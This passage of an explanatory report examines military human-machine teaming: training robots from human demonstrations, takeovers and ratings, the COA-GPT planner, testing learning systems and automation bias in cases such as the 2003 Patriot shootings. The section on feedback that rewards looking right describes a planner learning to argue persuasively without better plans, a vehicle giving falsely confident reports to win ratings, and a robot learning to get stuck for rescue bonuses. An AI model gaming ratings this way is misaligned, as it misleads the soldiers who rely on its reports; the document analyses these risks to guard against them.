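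Consent is harder to fix. The cadets in the command-post study volunteered, gave written consent and received $50. A soldier whose commander orders the unit to wear sensors can't freely refuse, and the soldier's agreement isn't entirely free either if the same commander writes their evaluation. Soldiers may lose the choice altogether if they are measured by sensors they don't wear and so can't take off. In GovCIO Media's *Under Pentagon’s Plans, There’s An ‘AI’ in Team*, Mark Draper of the Air Force Research Laboratory says that sensors are becoming able to measure people's physiology without being attached to them.

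Draper justifies the measurements as a way to improve team performance, and its proposed "synthetic partner" would also look after the airman's physical, mental and emotional state. That is a reasonable argument for taking the measurements, especially since armies already require medical checks for dangerous jobs, but it doesn't justify keeping them. A heart recording that an army collects to time a drone's messages may also reveal an illness or a hangover, and the Belgian project shows that monitoring can inform decisions about a soldier's career, even if the aim there was to help.

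An army could delete the raw recordings once the software has made its estimate, and bar commanders from using the estimates in evaluations or discipline. It could also let soldiers switch the monitoring off without giving a reason. The machine would then have to work acceptably without the readings, which it must do anyway because some sensors will fail.

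## How soldiers teach and correct the machine

A machine can learn much more from a deliberate correction than from a soldier's pulse. Suppose the example crew's left-hand vehicle keeps choosing routes along a skyline, where an enemy can see it from far away. Sensors might detect that its operator is tense, but not which route she would have preferred, so she has to show or tell the vehicle.

Better training before deployment would prevent only some of these faults, because developers don't know where the vehicle will fight or against whom. Training on a flat range, for example, would not penalize its tendency to drive along skylines. An enemy who notices that it now usually takes sunken tracks can mine them. Orders also change, so a fast, noisy route may be right for an attack one day and wrong for reconnaissance the next, and the vehicle can't tell from terrain data which mission it is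 on.

The Army programme's third aim, soldier-guided AI adaptation, is for crews to fix such faults themselves. *Cycle-of-Learning for Autonomous Systems from Human Interaction* (Waytowich, Goecks and Lawhern, 2018) sorts the methods for this by who is in control. In a demonstration, the human does the whole task and the machine copies it. In an intervention, the machine does the task and the human takes over when it errs. In evaluative feedback, the machine stays in control and the human only rates what it does.

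### Copying and taking over

To give a demonstration, the operator drives the vehicle past several ridges while software records what the sensors detected and how she steered. The software then adjusts the vehicle's policy to match her choices as closely as possible, usually by minimizing the squared differences between the two. If she steered 10 degrees left where the policy would have steered 4, the squared difference is 36. Nobody has to define a good route in numbers, and the vehicle learns the basics quickly.

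But the recordings contain only the situations the operator got into. A good driver rarely slides into a ditch, so the vehicle never learns how to get out of one. A small steering error also takes the vehicle slightly off the driver's path, where it has fewer examples to copy, so the next error tends to be larger. Recording enough situations takes many hours. Waytowich and colleagues cite a self-driving car that learned from about 100 hours of driving.

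Interventions fill in the missing examples. The vehicle drives, the operator takes control when it heads for the skyline, and the software adds her recovery to the recordings. The new examples come from the places where the vehicle goes wrong, and she may also save it from damage. But she has to watch it constantly, so she can't safely supervise three others while it learns this way.

### Learning from ratings

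Rating a machine's driving takes less skill than driving it, since many people can recognise a good route that they couldn't drive themselves. TAMER, software that W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, learns from such ratings. It assumes that the trainer has a consistent standard, H(s,a), which gives a rating for taking action a in situation s. The software can't observe H, so it builds an estimate, Ĥ, from the ratings it receives.

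Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, fit the estimate by weighted least squares. For each rating h, the error is

w × [Ĥ(s,a) − h]²

and the software adjusts Ĥ to make the average error as small as possible. It then takes whichever action has the highest predicted rating in the current situation.

In an invented example, the left-hand vehicle has met the same kind of ridge eight times, and the operator has rated its choice each time as bad (−1), neutral (0) or good (+1). The ratings have equal weight.

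| Action | Ratings | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the skyline | −1, −1, +1 | −0.33 |
| Drive below the crest | +1, +1, 0 | +0.67 |
| Take the stream bed | 0, +1 | +0.50 |

When each action has its own prediction, the squared error is smallest when the prediction equals that action's average rating. For driving below the crest, a prediction of 0.67 gives a total squared error of 0.67, compared with 1 for a prediction of 1 and 2 for a prediction of 0. The vehicle therefore drives below the crest. If it gets stuck after heavy rain and the operator rates the choice −1, the average falls to 0.25, and the vehicle takes the stream bed next time.

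One rating from the operator has changed the vehicle's behaviour without any programming, and a careless rating would have changed it too. The vehicle selects each action based only on the next rating it is likely to receive, so the operator has to foresee where an action will lead and rate it accordingly.

The weight w accounts for the time people take to react. Warnell and colleagues applied each rating only to actions from about 0.2 to 4 seconds earlier. That suited their test, the Atari game *Bowling*, in which trainers usually waited to see how many pins fell. It would work less well on the ridge. If the vehicle made its bad turn 20 seconds before it appeared on the skyline, a four-second window would miss the turn, and the bad rating would apply to driving straight ahead. A longer window would include the turn, but also many actions that didn't cause the problem.

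Deep TAMER's main advance was learning from raw images. The original TAMER used a linear model, which couldn't handle the 51,200 numbers in two frames of the game. Warnell and colleagues first trained a neural network to compress the frames to 100 numbers, then trained the software to predict the ratings from those. The software also stored and reused old ratings, so it could keep learning between new ones.

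Nine people each spent 15 minutes training an agent to play *Bowling*, after ten minutes of practice. On average, the agents overtook their trainers' scores within seven minutes, and six of the nine ended up better than their trainers. This shows that a teacher needn't be an expert performer. *Bowling* is an unusually favourable case, though, because anyone can judge a throw by watching the pins fall. Trainers also gave about 1,000 ratings in 15 minutes, or roughly one a second. No operator could keep up that pace under fire, so ratings this frequent belong in rehearsals.

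*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), a study by Duke University and the Army Research Laboratory, made rating less laborious. Trainers moved a mouse pointer up and down a scale while they watched, instead of pressing buttons. The software added each rating to the game's score and used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns which ones lead to the most reward over time. The agent could therefore learn from consequences the trainer hadn't foreseen. A second model learned to imitate the trainer's ratings so that it could take over.

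Fifty adults with no training in the tasks each guided agents for ten minutes per game. In a treasure hunt and a game of hide-and-seek, the agents' success rates were up to 30% higher than those of agents that learned without people. In *Bowling*, human guidance helped only slightly. The 15 trainers who scored highest on tests of skills such as mental rotation produced better agents, so an army that relied on human ratings would need to consider who gives them.

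### The Cycle-of-Learning

Demonstrations are most useful when a machine cannot yet do a task, and ratings are most useful once it does the task fairly well. The Cycle-of-Learning, a concept that Waytowich and colleagues proposed, therefore starts with demonstrations and uses ratings later, as a person might when teaching someone else.

1. The human demonstrates the task. The software copies her and also infers a reward function, a scoring rule that would explain her choices.
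2. The machine tries the task and she takes over when necessary. Her takeovers join the demonstrations and help to train a "critic", a program that estimates how well an action will turn out.
3. She stops steering and only rates. The ratings refine the critic, the policy and the scoring rule.
4. The machine practises by reinforcement learning without her, scoring itself by the rule it has learned.

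The system could move to the next stage when the machine reaches a set standard, when the human has no more time for the current kind of teaching, or when the critic estimates that the machine's actions are better than the human's. The last is the riskiest, because a critic that has learned to rate actions incorrectly will also misjudge when the machine no longer needs teaching.

In *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems*, Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018) built the first two stages. Four participants used a realistic simulator to teach a drone to land within half a metre of the centre of a platform on a ground vehicle. After ten episodes of demonstration followed by ten of intervention, the drone landed successfully 90.25% of the time. Its success rate was 76.25% after 20 episodes of demonstration alone, even though these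 provided more human data. The combined method used 32% less data on average across all amounts of training.

Four people are too few to establish the size of the gain, but a plausible cause is that demonstrations mostly showed tidy descents, whereas interventions showed how to recover from a bad one. Training on interventions alone did worst, because a drone that starts with random behaviour gives its teacher little to build on. A standard reinforcement learning method failed to learn the same task in 1,000 episodes, though its only feedback was whether each landing had succeeded.

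A drone that has learned to imitate its teacher can get worse when it switches to reinforcement learning, because the two methods train its policy toward different goals. *Integrating Behavior Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Improved Performance* (Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues, 2019) keeps both goals throughout training. Its software minimises a weighted sum of errors, including the difference between the policy's actions and the human's, and the critic's mistakes in predicting reward. It first trains the policy and the critic on demonstrations alone. After that, every update draws 25% of its examples from the human and 75% from the machine's own experience. Goecks and colleagues report that this method avoided the drop in performance and learned faster than the best earlier methods.

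### Teachers who are late, inconsistent or wrong

All these methods depend on how human teachers behave. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm on three tasks. They mostly took over when the robot had stopped making progress, not as soon as it made a bad move, as earlier simulations had often assumed. Their corrections were worse than their own full demonstrations, and often worse than what the robot eventually learned to do. Sometimes the person was using a different good method, such as grasping an object from the left when the robot was learning to grasp it from the right.

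Late takeovers matter because some methods rely heavily on takeover timing. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes one that counts the start of a takeover as a penalty. If the operator hesitates before rescuing the left-hand vehicle, the penalty applies first to whatever the vehicle was doing when the takeover began.

Teegavarapu and colleagues treat a correction as a hint. The robot gets a bonus for trying what the human did, but whether it keeps doing so depends on the task's success. A robot that earns extra reward whenever someone rescues it may learn to get stuck, so they use two critics and count the bonus in only one, which prevents it from spreading back to the mistake that caused the takeover. Success rates rose by 10–50% over competing methods in simulation and on real robots. However, the method needs a reliable signal of success. A robot arm can get one when it finishes its task, but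 a scout robot doesn't get one when it reports that a wood is empty.

Several other 2026 projects address the same weaknesses. *ROVE* (2026) treats takeovers of humanoid robots as varying in quality, since these robots are hard to steer and a clumsy takeover can make the robot behave worse afterwards. *ReF-HIL* (2026) uses people's successful attempts as a reference, so that the critic is less likely to undervalue a good correction. UniIntervene++ hands most takeovers to a second learning program and keeps the human as a safety backup. That would free the operator to watch other vehicles, but somebody would also have to check the second program.

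In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026), the operator wears a display that shows the robot's intended motion over the real scene, so she can take over before it makes a mistake. The system then pairs the rejected plan with her correction, and the robot learns to prefer the correction without carrying out the bad plan. This would be especially valuable for an armed vehicle, but it works only if the operator is watching the preview.

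*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) re-examined the data from the 50 GUIDE trainers and found that the same person often gave very different ratings to nearly identical behaviour at different times. Ji and Chen think trainers' standards rise during training, so a trainer may praise an agent for exploring at first, then mark it down for wandering. They also list fatigue among the likely causes of bad ratings, but didn't measure it.

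The remedy is to compare ratings only within short periods. The software takes ten clips from about five seconds, compares the ratings for all 45 pairs, and learns which clip in each pair the trainer preferred. It treats a difference of less than 5% of the scale as a tie. Because the ratings in each pair were given seconds apart, it no longer matters if the trainer is harsher in the afternoon than in the morning, though it still matters if she has stopped paying attention. With the 15 best trainers, this method beat GUIDE in all three games, but with all 50 it did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure hunt.

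Ji and Chen then trained a separate model of each person's preferences and had all 50 models vote on every pair. Voting gave the best results with either group, and in two games it beat a scoring rule that experts had designed. But a crew of seven can't provide 50 sets of preferences, so an army would have to pool ratings from many crews, and those crews may want different things.

### Correcting a plan in words

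Soldiers can also correct software that plans for a whole force. COA-GPT, from the Army Research Laboratory, uses a large language model to draft courses of action, which are military plan options that set out which forces do what, where and in what order. Goecks and Waytowich (2024) gave the model excerpts from military doctrine, the mission, a description of the terrain and a list of friendly and enemy units. The model returned a plan with one command for every friendly unit, and other software drew it on a map. A planner could then ask for changes in ordinary English.

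Unlike the other methods, this one adds the correction to the text the model works from instead of retraining the model. A planner can change a plan in seconds, without thousands of examples, but the model will make the same mistake in the next session unless someone saves the instruction.

For the 2024 test, Goecks and Waytowich used a military version of the strategy game *StarCraft II*, in which a friendly force had to cross a river and destroy the enemy on the other side. Each version of COA-GPT produced five plans, and each plan ran ten times. The human feedback consisted of two standard instructions. The first was to attack the enemy's aircraft with both aviation units, and the second was to send a scout to one bridge and split the rest of the force against the enemy's artillery. On average, the best version scored 3.4% below a human expert but above the earlier AI methods.

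That result is less impressive than it sounds. The game is mostly deterministic, so the 50 runs per version are closer to five independent results. The enemy followed a script, with fixed defensive positions and one fixed patrol. Every plan also received the same feedback, so the test shows that the model can follow a good instruction, but not that a planner under pressure would think of one.

COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the earlier AI methods, while the human expert lost the fewest. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this is because COA-GPT gave its orders once, at the start, whereas the others kept adjusting theirs. The scoring partly hid the losses, because a plan gained ten points for each enemy unit destroyed and lost ten for each friendly one. Trading units one for one therefore left the score unchanged, though few commanders would consider such a trade neutral.

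That test used a version of GPT-4, a language model that is now far out of date, so the scores are a poor guide to what the system can do today. The laboratory took COA-GPT to Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large Army experiment at Fort Irwin, California, on 17–29 July 2026. By then leaders could direct it by sketching on a shared map. A sketch can be clearer than an instruction such as "go round the north side", which doesn't specify the distance. According to the laboratory's announcement on DVIDS, the US military's media service, the system can cut planning from hours or days to seconds. The announcement gives no performance results from the exercise, so it is evidence that soldiers used the system but not that their plans improved.

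### Feedback that rewards looking right

A planner who approves a draft plan is judging how good it looks, since nobody has carried it out yet. COA-GPT's instructions also require the model to explain why each plan is feasible and suitable, so every draft includes an argument for it. If developers later trained the model on which drafts planners approved, it could learn to argue more persuasively without producing better plans.

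Robots can learn the same lesson. Suppose the example crew's operator gives good ratings when the vehicle's reports are prompt and definite. The vehicle may learn to call an unclear shape a trailer immediately, because "unknown, still looking" earns a lower rating and she can't mark it down for a mistake she never discovers.

Combining ratings with a measure of real success helps, but the two must be balanced carefully. In GUIDE's treasure hunt, the agent loses one point for each step and gains ten for finding the treasure, while the trainer rates its behavior from −1 to +1. A trainer who gives +1 to every step that looks purposeful therefore cancels the step penalty, leaving the agent little incentive to finish quickly.

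Armies could have crews rate the machine's output again after the mission, when they know what was under the netting. Staff could test each draft plan against several enemy responses in simulation before approving it. Both methods let people judge the machine's work by its results instead of how it looks, although many missions end without anyone finding out what the machine missed.

### Units that teach different lessons

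Even good teaching creates a problem if each unit does its own. Suppose one crew teaches its vehicle to stop and report whenever it detects movement, because the crew works among villages. Another crew, in open desert, teaches the same model to keep driving. Each crew can predict its own vehicle. Then the desert crew loses its vehicle and borrows one from the first crew. During an attack, the borrowed vehicle detects movement and stops in the open.

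Pooling everyone's ratings, as Ji and Chen did, would keep the vehicles' behavior alike, but behavior based on average ratings from a village and a desert may suit neither place. A common base version with a small set of local changes on top is more promising. A crew that borrows a vehicle could see those changes in plain language, such as "stops on detecting movement", and switch them off. Lessons that several units learn independently, such as avoiding skylines, could go into the base version.

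### Testing a machine that keeps learning

The harder problem is that every lesson creates an untested version of the machine. US policy requires autonomous weapons to work under realistic conditions, and testing last month's version doesn't show that today's version will. Teaching a vehicle to avoid skylines might also make it avoid bridges, and the crew may not find out until it fails to cross one.

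Repeating the tests takes many runs. Suppose the Army wants 95% confidence that a vehicle makes a dangerous mistake in fewer than 1% of missions. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of completing n missions without one would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 299 missions. A vehicle that learns every night would therefore have to complete 299 missions without a dangerous mistake every night. At ten minutes each, 20 computers could simulate them in about two and a half hours. That is feasible for one vehicle but may not be for hundreds that have each learned something different. The result would also depend on how accurately the simulator represents real missions.

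The simplest solution is to separate teaching from updating. Crews would record corrections during the mission. Every few weeks, a test team would combine them into a new version, check it on old and new tasks, and keep the previous version in case the new one has problems. Keeping the original demonstrations in every update, as Goecks and colleagues did in 2019, should also make the machine less likely to lose old skills, but each version would still need testing.

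But slow updates remove much of the appeal of field teaching. In their drone experiment, Goecks and colleagues updated the policy while people were still correcting it, and argued that long delays make training unstable because the teacher has to keep correcting a fault without seeing any effect. A crew that has to wait three weeks for its vehicle to stop driving along skylines may give up correcting it.

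How soon the machine should apply a lesson depends on the harm a bad lesson could do. A vehicle could change its route preferences immediately, as long as limits that learning can't alter keep it away from friendly positions and out of forbidden areas. Changes that affect how it identifies targets or uses its gun should wait for a full test. The two kinds of change can't be fully separated, though, because a new route can bring new people within range of the gun.

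Systems that don't learn from their users need retesting too. DVIDS reports that COA-GPT has a "plug-and-play architecture", which lets researchers swap components without rebuilding the system. If they replace the language model, the same orders and doctrine may produce different plans, and planners will have to learn the new model's weaknesses.

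## When soldiers rely on the machine too much or too little

Until planners have learned a new model's weaknesses, they will probably accept some bad plans and reject some good ones. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". Either can get soldiers killed, because a gunner who fires at whatever the software labels hostile may hit a friendly vehicle, and one who ignores the software may miss an enemy vehicle it found.

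Parasuraman and Riley blamed much disuse on false alarms. They called it "abuse" to automate a job without regard for the people who have to work with the result. The Boeing 737 MAX is a civilian example. Its software could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading, and Boeing left the software out of the flight manuals, so pilots who had never heard of it couldn't judge how far to trust it. A 2025 paper by Lieutenant Colonel Shannon Beers, which Air University's *Human-Machine Teaming and the Human-Technology Interface* summarises, links these decisions to the deaths of 346 people.

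The aim is calibrated trust, which matches the machine's reliability. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) adds that trust should have good resolution, meaning that it changes noticeably when reliability changes, and should be specific to a function and a moment rather than to the whole machine. Suppose the example crew's left-hand vehicle handles 95% of ditches and 55% of muddy tracks, and meets both equally often. An operator who expects it to succeed 75% of the time everywhere is right on average, but she will intervene too much at ditches and too little in mud.

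### An operator who seems well calibrated

In another invented example, software recommends firing on 100 targets, of which 90 are enemy vehicles. The operator accepts 95% of the correct recommendations and 70% of the wrong ones.

| | She accepts | She rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 90 right recommendations | 85.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 wrong recommendations | 7 | 3 |

She accepts 92.5% of the advice from software that is right 90% of the time. Out of every 100 recommendations, she rejects only three of the ten errors, along with four or five good recommendations. She therefore makes the right decision in 88.5 cases, whereas automatic acceptance would have been right in 90. An evaluator who compared only her acceptance rate with the software's accuracy would miss this and think her trust was almost perfectly calibrated.

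The check prevents three wrongful strikes and lets 4.5 enemy vehicles go, so it is still worth having if a wrongful strike is more than one and a half times as bad as a missed enemy vehicle. Most commanders would say it is much worse than that. If the software were recommending detours instead of targets, the check might only waste time. Even with the check, soldiers approve seven of the ten wrongful strikes.

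### Rare, hard cases and lost practice

An operator can miss seven errors out of ten without being lazy. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants, explains why. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, including taking over when the automation fails. By then something has usually gone wrong, so she needs more skill than normal, but she has had less practice because the automation has been doing the work.

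Manual skill and the ability to diagnose faults both fade without use. The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of what the machine is doing, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that plant operators who worked by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, while a soldier who takes over a robotic vehicle at the edge of a ditch has a few seconds to build that picture.

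Watching the machine continuously isn't a solution either. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention for only about half an hour on something that rarely changes. She also worried that the automated plants of her time depended on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation wouldn't have. Armies could face the same problem in a few years, when some soldiers will supervise robotic vehicles without ever having driven one across country.

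Aviation has already had such accidents. Air University summarises a 2025 paper by Major Justin Gates on Air France Flight 447, whose autopilot disconnected after the aircraft lost its airspeed data. The pilots were poorly prepared to take manual control so suddenly, and the aircraft crashed.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 22 March they hit a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The Register (2004) reports that on 2 April two Patriots hit a US Navy F/A-18C returning to its carrier and killed the pilot.

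The batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles but could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the defense secretary, the system classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. The Tornado was probably the one classified as an anti-radiation missile, because US Central Command concluded that the crew who shot it down fired in "perceived self-defense". *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) adds that the crew followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

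The crews had little information to check the classification against. Their screens showed the computers' conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. The system could also send an aircraft a coded signal asking it to identify itself, but Central Command found that the Tornado's equipment for answering had failed. The Defense Science Board said this identification system performed very poorly throughout the war, as it had in many exercises. The batteries had no reliable shared picture from ships and radar aircraft, and some had a weak link even to their own battalion headquarters. The board's public summary doesn't give the time either crew had to decide, and its full report is classified.

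According to The Register, Britain's Ministry of Defence blamed a "system error" in the Tornado's case, and also described the American troops as inexperienced, heavily reliant on technology and short of equipment that could have helped them recognise the aircraft. The Defense Science Board put more of the responsibility on the Patriot's design and training. The system worked largely automatically, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software.

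That training made sense for a heavy missile attack, when crews would have no time to question each target. But this war had nine engagements of enemy missiles and about 41,000 allied flights. The two aircraft amount to fewer than one mistake per 20,000 flights, but they also make up two of the 11 targets in the board's summary, or 18%. A crew can therefore be right to trust the software in one war and wrong to trust the same software as much in another.

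The board recommended giving operators more control, repairing the identification system and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft. More control alone would have helped the least, because a crew that sees only an icon has no good reason to overrule the machine.

Overruling the machine can also be a fatal mistake. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

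### Knowledge of AI and wrong advice

The Patriot crews learned to trust one particular system. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked whether general knowledge of AI affects how readily people follow a machine. They surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to classify each of ten aircraft as friendly or enemy from features such as wing and tail shape. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then gave advice, randomly chosen to be right or wrong, and the participant could switch answers.

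When the advice came from AI, people with the least background in AI (a combined measure of knowledge, familiarity and experience) switched their answers 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think this is because a little knowledge makes people overconfident, while people with none are wary and people with a lot know AI's limitations.

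The explanation is plausible, but the differences are modest, and the upper end of the curve includes only the 25 participants who answered both knowledge questions correctly. The survey also counted every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong. Someone who switches less may be better at spotting bad advice or may just be stubborn, so the curve shows how much people relied on AI but not how well calibrated that reliance was.

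In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. On the easier pictures, where participants could check the answer for themselves, the cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time and the comparison group did so 18.2% of the time. The researchers adjusted these figures for age, sex, AI background, attitudes to AI and performance in practice rounds.

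This is encouraging, though military education may not be the cause. The cadets attended one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries and answered three years earlier. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right. The public got 52%, about what they would get by guessing. The analysis adjusts for this difference, but people who are guessing have good reason to take advice.

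Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups failed to follow correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which they interpret as a sign of algorithm aversion. That figure is hard to use because it appears to include people whose first answer was already right, so they had nothing to change.

### Reported trust and measured reliance

The cadets' stated attitudes wouldn't have predicted their behavior. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average trust in AI was 0.61, slightly above the public's 0.59, yet they followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did.

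Lee and See explain such gaps by treating trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. An operator may trust a robot's self-driving mode but have no time to switch it on, or distrust it but use it because she is overloaded. They cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire caught 53.4% of the automation's failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%, so an army that chose low scorers for their vigilance would have chosen the people who missed more failures.

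At the 2020 robotic-vehicle trial at Fort Carson, Brewer and colleagues recorded both gunnery scores and the soldiers' reported trust in the robots. Four crews, each with a driver and a gunner for one robot, reached a qualifying score in 23 of 28 live-fire engagements, and most of the failures came from the least experienced crew. But on a trustworthiness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, the drivers rated the robot 1.57 on average and the gunners rated it 3.50.

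Despite the good scores, the crews did many tasks by hand and were slow to use the new technology, even after substantial training. They may well have been right to do so, because the robots had technical faults and safety rules limited their speed in autonomous mode. Brewer and colleagues didn't compare the ratings with a measure of the robots' reliability, so the ratings could reflect either disuse or good judgement.

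The gunners also rated the robot's self-driving as poor, although they never used it. Brewer and colleagues think the gunners may have picked up this opinion from the drivers. Lee and See likewise list reputation and gossip among the things that shape trust. If this happens in ordinary units, one crew's bad week with a vehicle could make a whole company distrust it, even after the fault is fixed. The sample was tiny, so this possibility still needs testing.

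The Army also ran a simulated version with West Point cadets. The Army Research Laboratory's *Research suggests Soldiers, AI are trusting one another* (2020) describes crews of three who worked with an armed robotic vehicle on a gunnery course. The simulation ran the real vehicle's software. Cadets drove the robot and operated its weapon, while researcher Ralph Brewer acted as commander. The researchers collected questionnaires, crew recordings, performance scores, and heart rate and skin measurements from a wristband.

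According to the announcement, the soldiers and the AI "demonstrated trust and cohesion", but it gives no figures to support this. The title goes further, though the vehicle has no attitude towards its crew that anyone could measure. The cadets may also have been more willing to use the system because a researcher was in command. The study's stated aim was to find good measures of team trust, and it is more useful as a trial of those measures than as evidence that soldiers trust robots.

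Armies can measure reliance more directly by logging each recommendation, whether the operator accepted it and, once known, whether it was right. That would give them the four numbers in the table above. Questionnaires are still useful for finding out why an operator rejected good advice, which the log can't show.

### Medics and like-minded software

Some decisions have no right answer to record. If two casualties need the only available surgeon, medics may reasonably disagree about whether to favour the one who could gain more years of life or the one who could recover a better quality of life. DARPA's In the Moment programme investigates whether people delegate such decisions more readily to software that applies the same priorities they do.

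Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran trials with DARPA's methods at Colchester and Brize Norton in October 2025. Researchers measured each participant's priorities in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. Next, AI imitated a lead medic whose priorities either matched the participant's or clashed with them. The participant reviewed the medic's decisions and chose whether to delegate to that medic. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, Dstl's March 2026 account, describes this procedure but gives no results.

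Participants learned only afterwards that the lead medic was an AI, so their attitudes to AI could not affect their choices. The trials can therefore show whether people prefer a like-minded decision-maker, but not whether they would delegate to one they knew was a machine.

A medic who prefers like-minded software wouldn't necessarily rely on it the right amount. When several priorities are reasonable, she has good grounds for choosing software that shares hers. But software that copies her priorities may also copy her mistakes, which she is unlikely to notice. The trials also measured whether a medic would favour a casualty from a similar military background. Under the Geneva Conventions, only urgent medical reasons can justify treating one wounded person before another, so designers shouldn't build that preference into the software, even if it makes medics more willing to delegate.

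### The human in the loop as a formality

Armies often answer worries about AI by promising that a person will approve its decisions. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Lauren Kahn (2025), who co-wrote both aircraft surveys, argues that this promise creates a false sense of security, because adding a person doesn't by itself reduce the risk. Adding a person can even increase the risk by giving a stressed operator more to do. For example, F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, because manual corrections make a crash more likely.

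Bainbridge had also argued that if an army uses a computer because it can weigh more factors faster than a person, the operator can't check its reasoning in real time and can only judge whether the answer looks acceptable.

More accurate software can weaken the operator's check further. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose the targeting software in the table improves until it is right 99% of the time, and the operator becomes less watchful and accepts 90% of its wrong advice. In 1,000 recommendations, the errors that get past her fall from 70 to nine, so the army is much better off. But she now stops only one of the software's ten errors, so her approval adds little protection.

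Approval makes somebody responsible for the strike, which is one reason the rules call for human judgement. That accountability has some value even when the check catches few errors. But if the soldier had no way to tell good advice from bad, she takes the blame for a decision she couldn't really make.

Kahn's argument is strongest when the operator sees only the machine's conclusion, as the Patriot crews mostly did, and weaker when she can examine the evidence herself. The cadets could compare each aircraft with a guide, and they seldom switched to a wrong answer. So for an operator's approval to be a real check, the army has to give her evidence that doesn't come from the software she is checking, and enough time to examine it.

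### Training, uncertainty and independent judgement

Training on failures is the most obvious remedy. Bainbridge suggested that operators work by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't possible. A simulator can show operators rare faults, but not faults that nobody has thought of, so they also need general strategies for unfamiliar faults. A 2025 thesis by Michael Brode, in Air University's collection, recommends training operators both with and without the automation.

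The direct evidence for this is thin. The West Point results are compatible with a benefit from training, but Kahn and colleagues didn't compare cadets who had taken a particular course with cadets who hadn't. A better experiment would show machine failures to a random half of the crews, and later count both the wrong advice each crew accepted and the right advice it rejected. If it counted only the wrong advice accepted, crews that had learned to reject everything would look like a success. Bainbridge also warned against adding artificial failures during real operations to keep people alert, because people would stop trusting the system.

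Showing uncertainty has better support, since it helped operators reject bad recommendations in the transparency experiments. The cadets also paid attention to information about reliability. They switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as having undergone "extensive testing and training" as when it was described as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the comparison group.

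However, the researchers in that experiment randomised the label and the correctness of the advice separately, so the cadets were responding to a label that had no connection with whether the advice was right. If a display shows 95% confidence when the software is right 70% of the time, it will mislead the soldiers who take the figure seriously. An army would therefore have to recheck the figure after every software update and whenever the enemy changes its camouflage.

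Operators can also record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Every participant in both aircraft surveys did this, so the surveys can't show whether it helps. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs get people to think critically about the machine's output and verify it independently.

An example with invented numbers shows why it could work. The software is again right about 90 of 100 targets. The operator, judging alone, is right about 80, and her errors are independent of the software's. They will disagree about 26 targets, including eight of the ten that the software gets wrong, whereas the operator in the table stopped three of the software's errors. When the two agree, they are right 97% of the time. But all 26 disagreements need a second look, including 18 where the software was right.

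The benefit shrinks if the operator and the software tend to make the same errors. Netting that fools the software may fool an operator looking at the same drone picture too. Independent judgement also takes effort. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which operators performed worse with computer assistance because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. The method therefore suits a crew that can spend a minute sending a robot for a second look at a shape in a wood, but not an anti-drone gunner who has two seconds to decide.

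## Whether the team does better than its members alone

The operator in the targeting example made slightly fewer right decisions than the software would have made alone, though she stopped three wrongful strikes. Supporters of teaming often promise more. Elizabeth Frost, a research psychologist who works on the US Air Force's planning trials, predicts in the Dayton Daily News article *Air Force advances AI tools* that human-machine teams will "outperform any person or machine working independently".

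### Human gain and team gain

A team can improve on the person without improving on the machine, so an evaluator needs two numbers:

human gain = team's score − human's score alone

team gain = team's score − score of the better member alone

Suppose the example crew's commander correctly identifies 70 of 100 shapes from the drone's video, the drone's software identifies 85, and the commander with the software's help identifies 80. (These numbers are invented.) The human gain is 80 − 70 = 10, and the team gain is 80 − 85 = −5. The software's maker could truthfully advertise that it makes commanders much better at the job, even though the army would identify more shapes by using the software alone.

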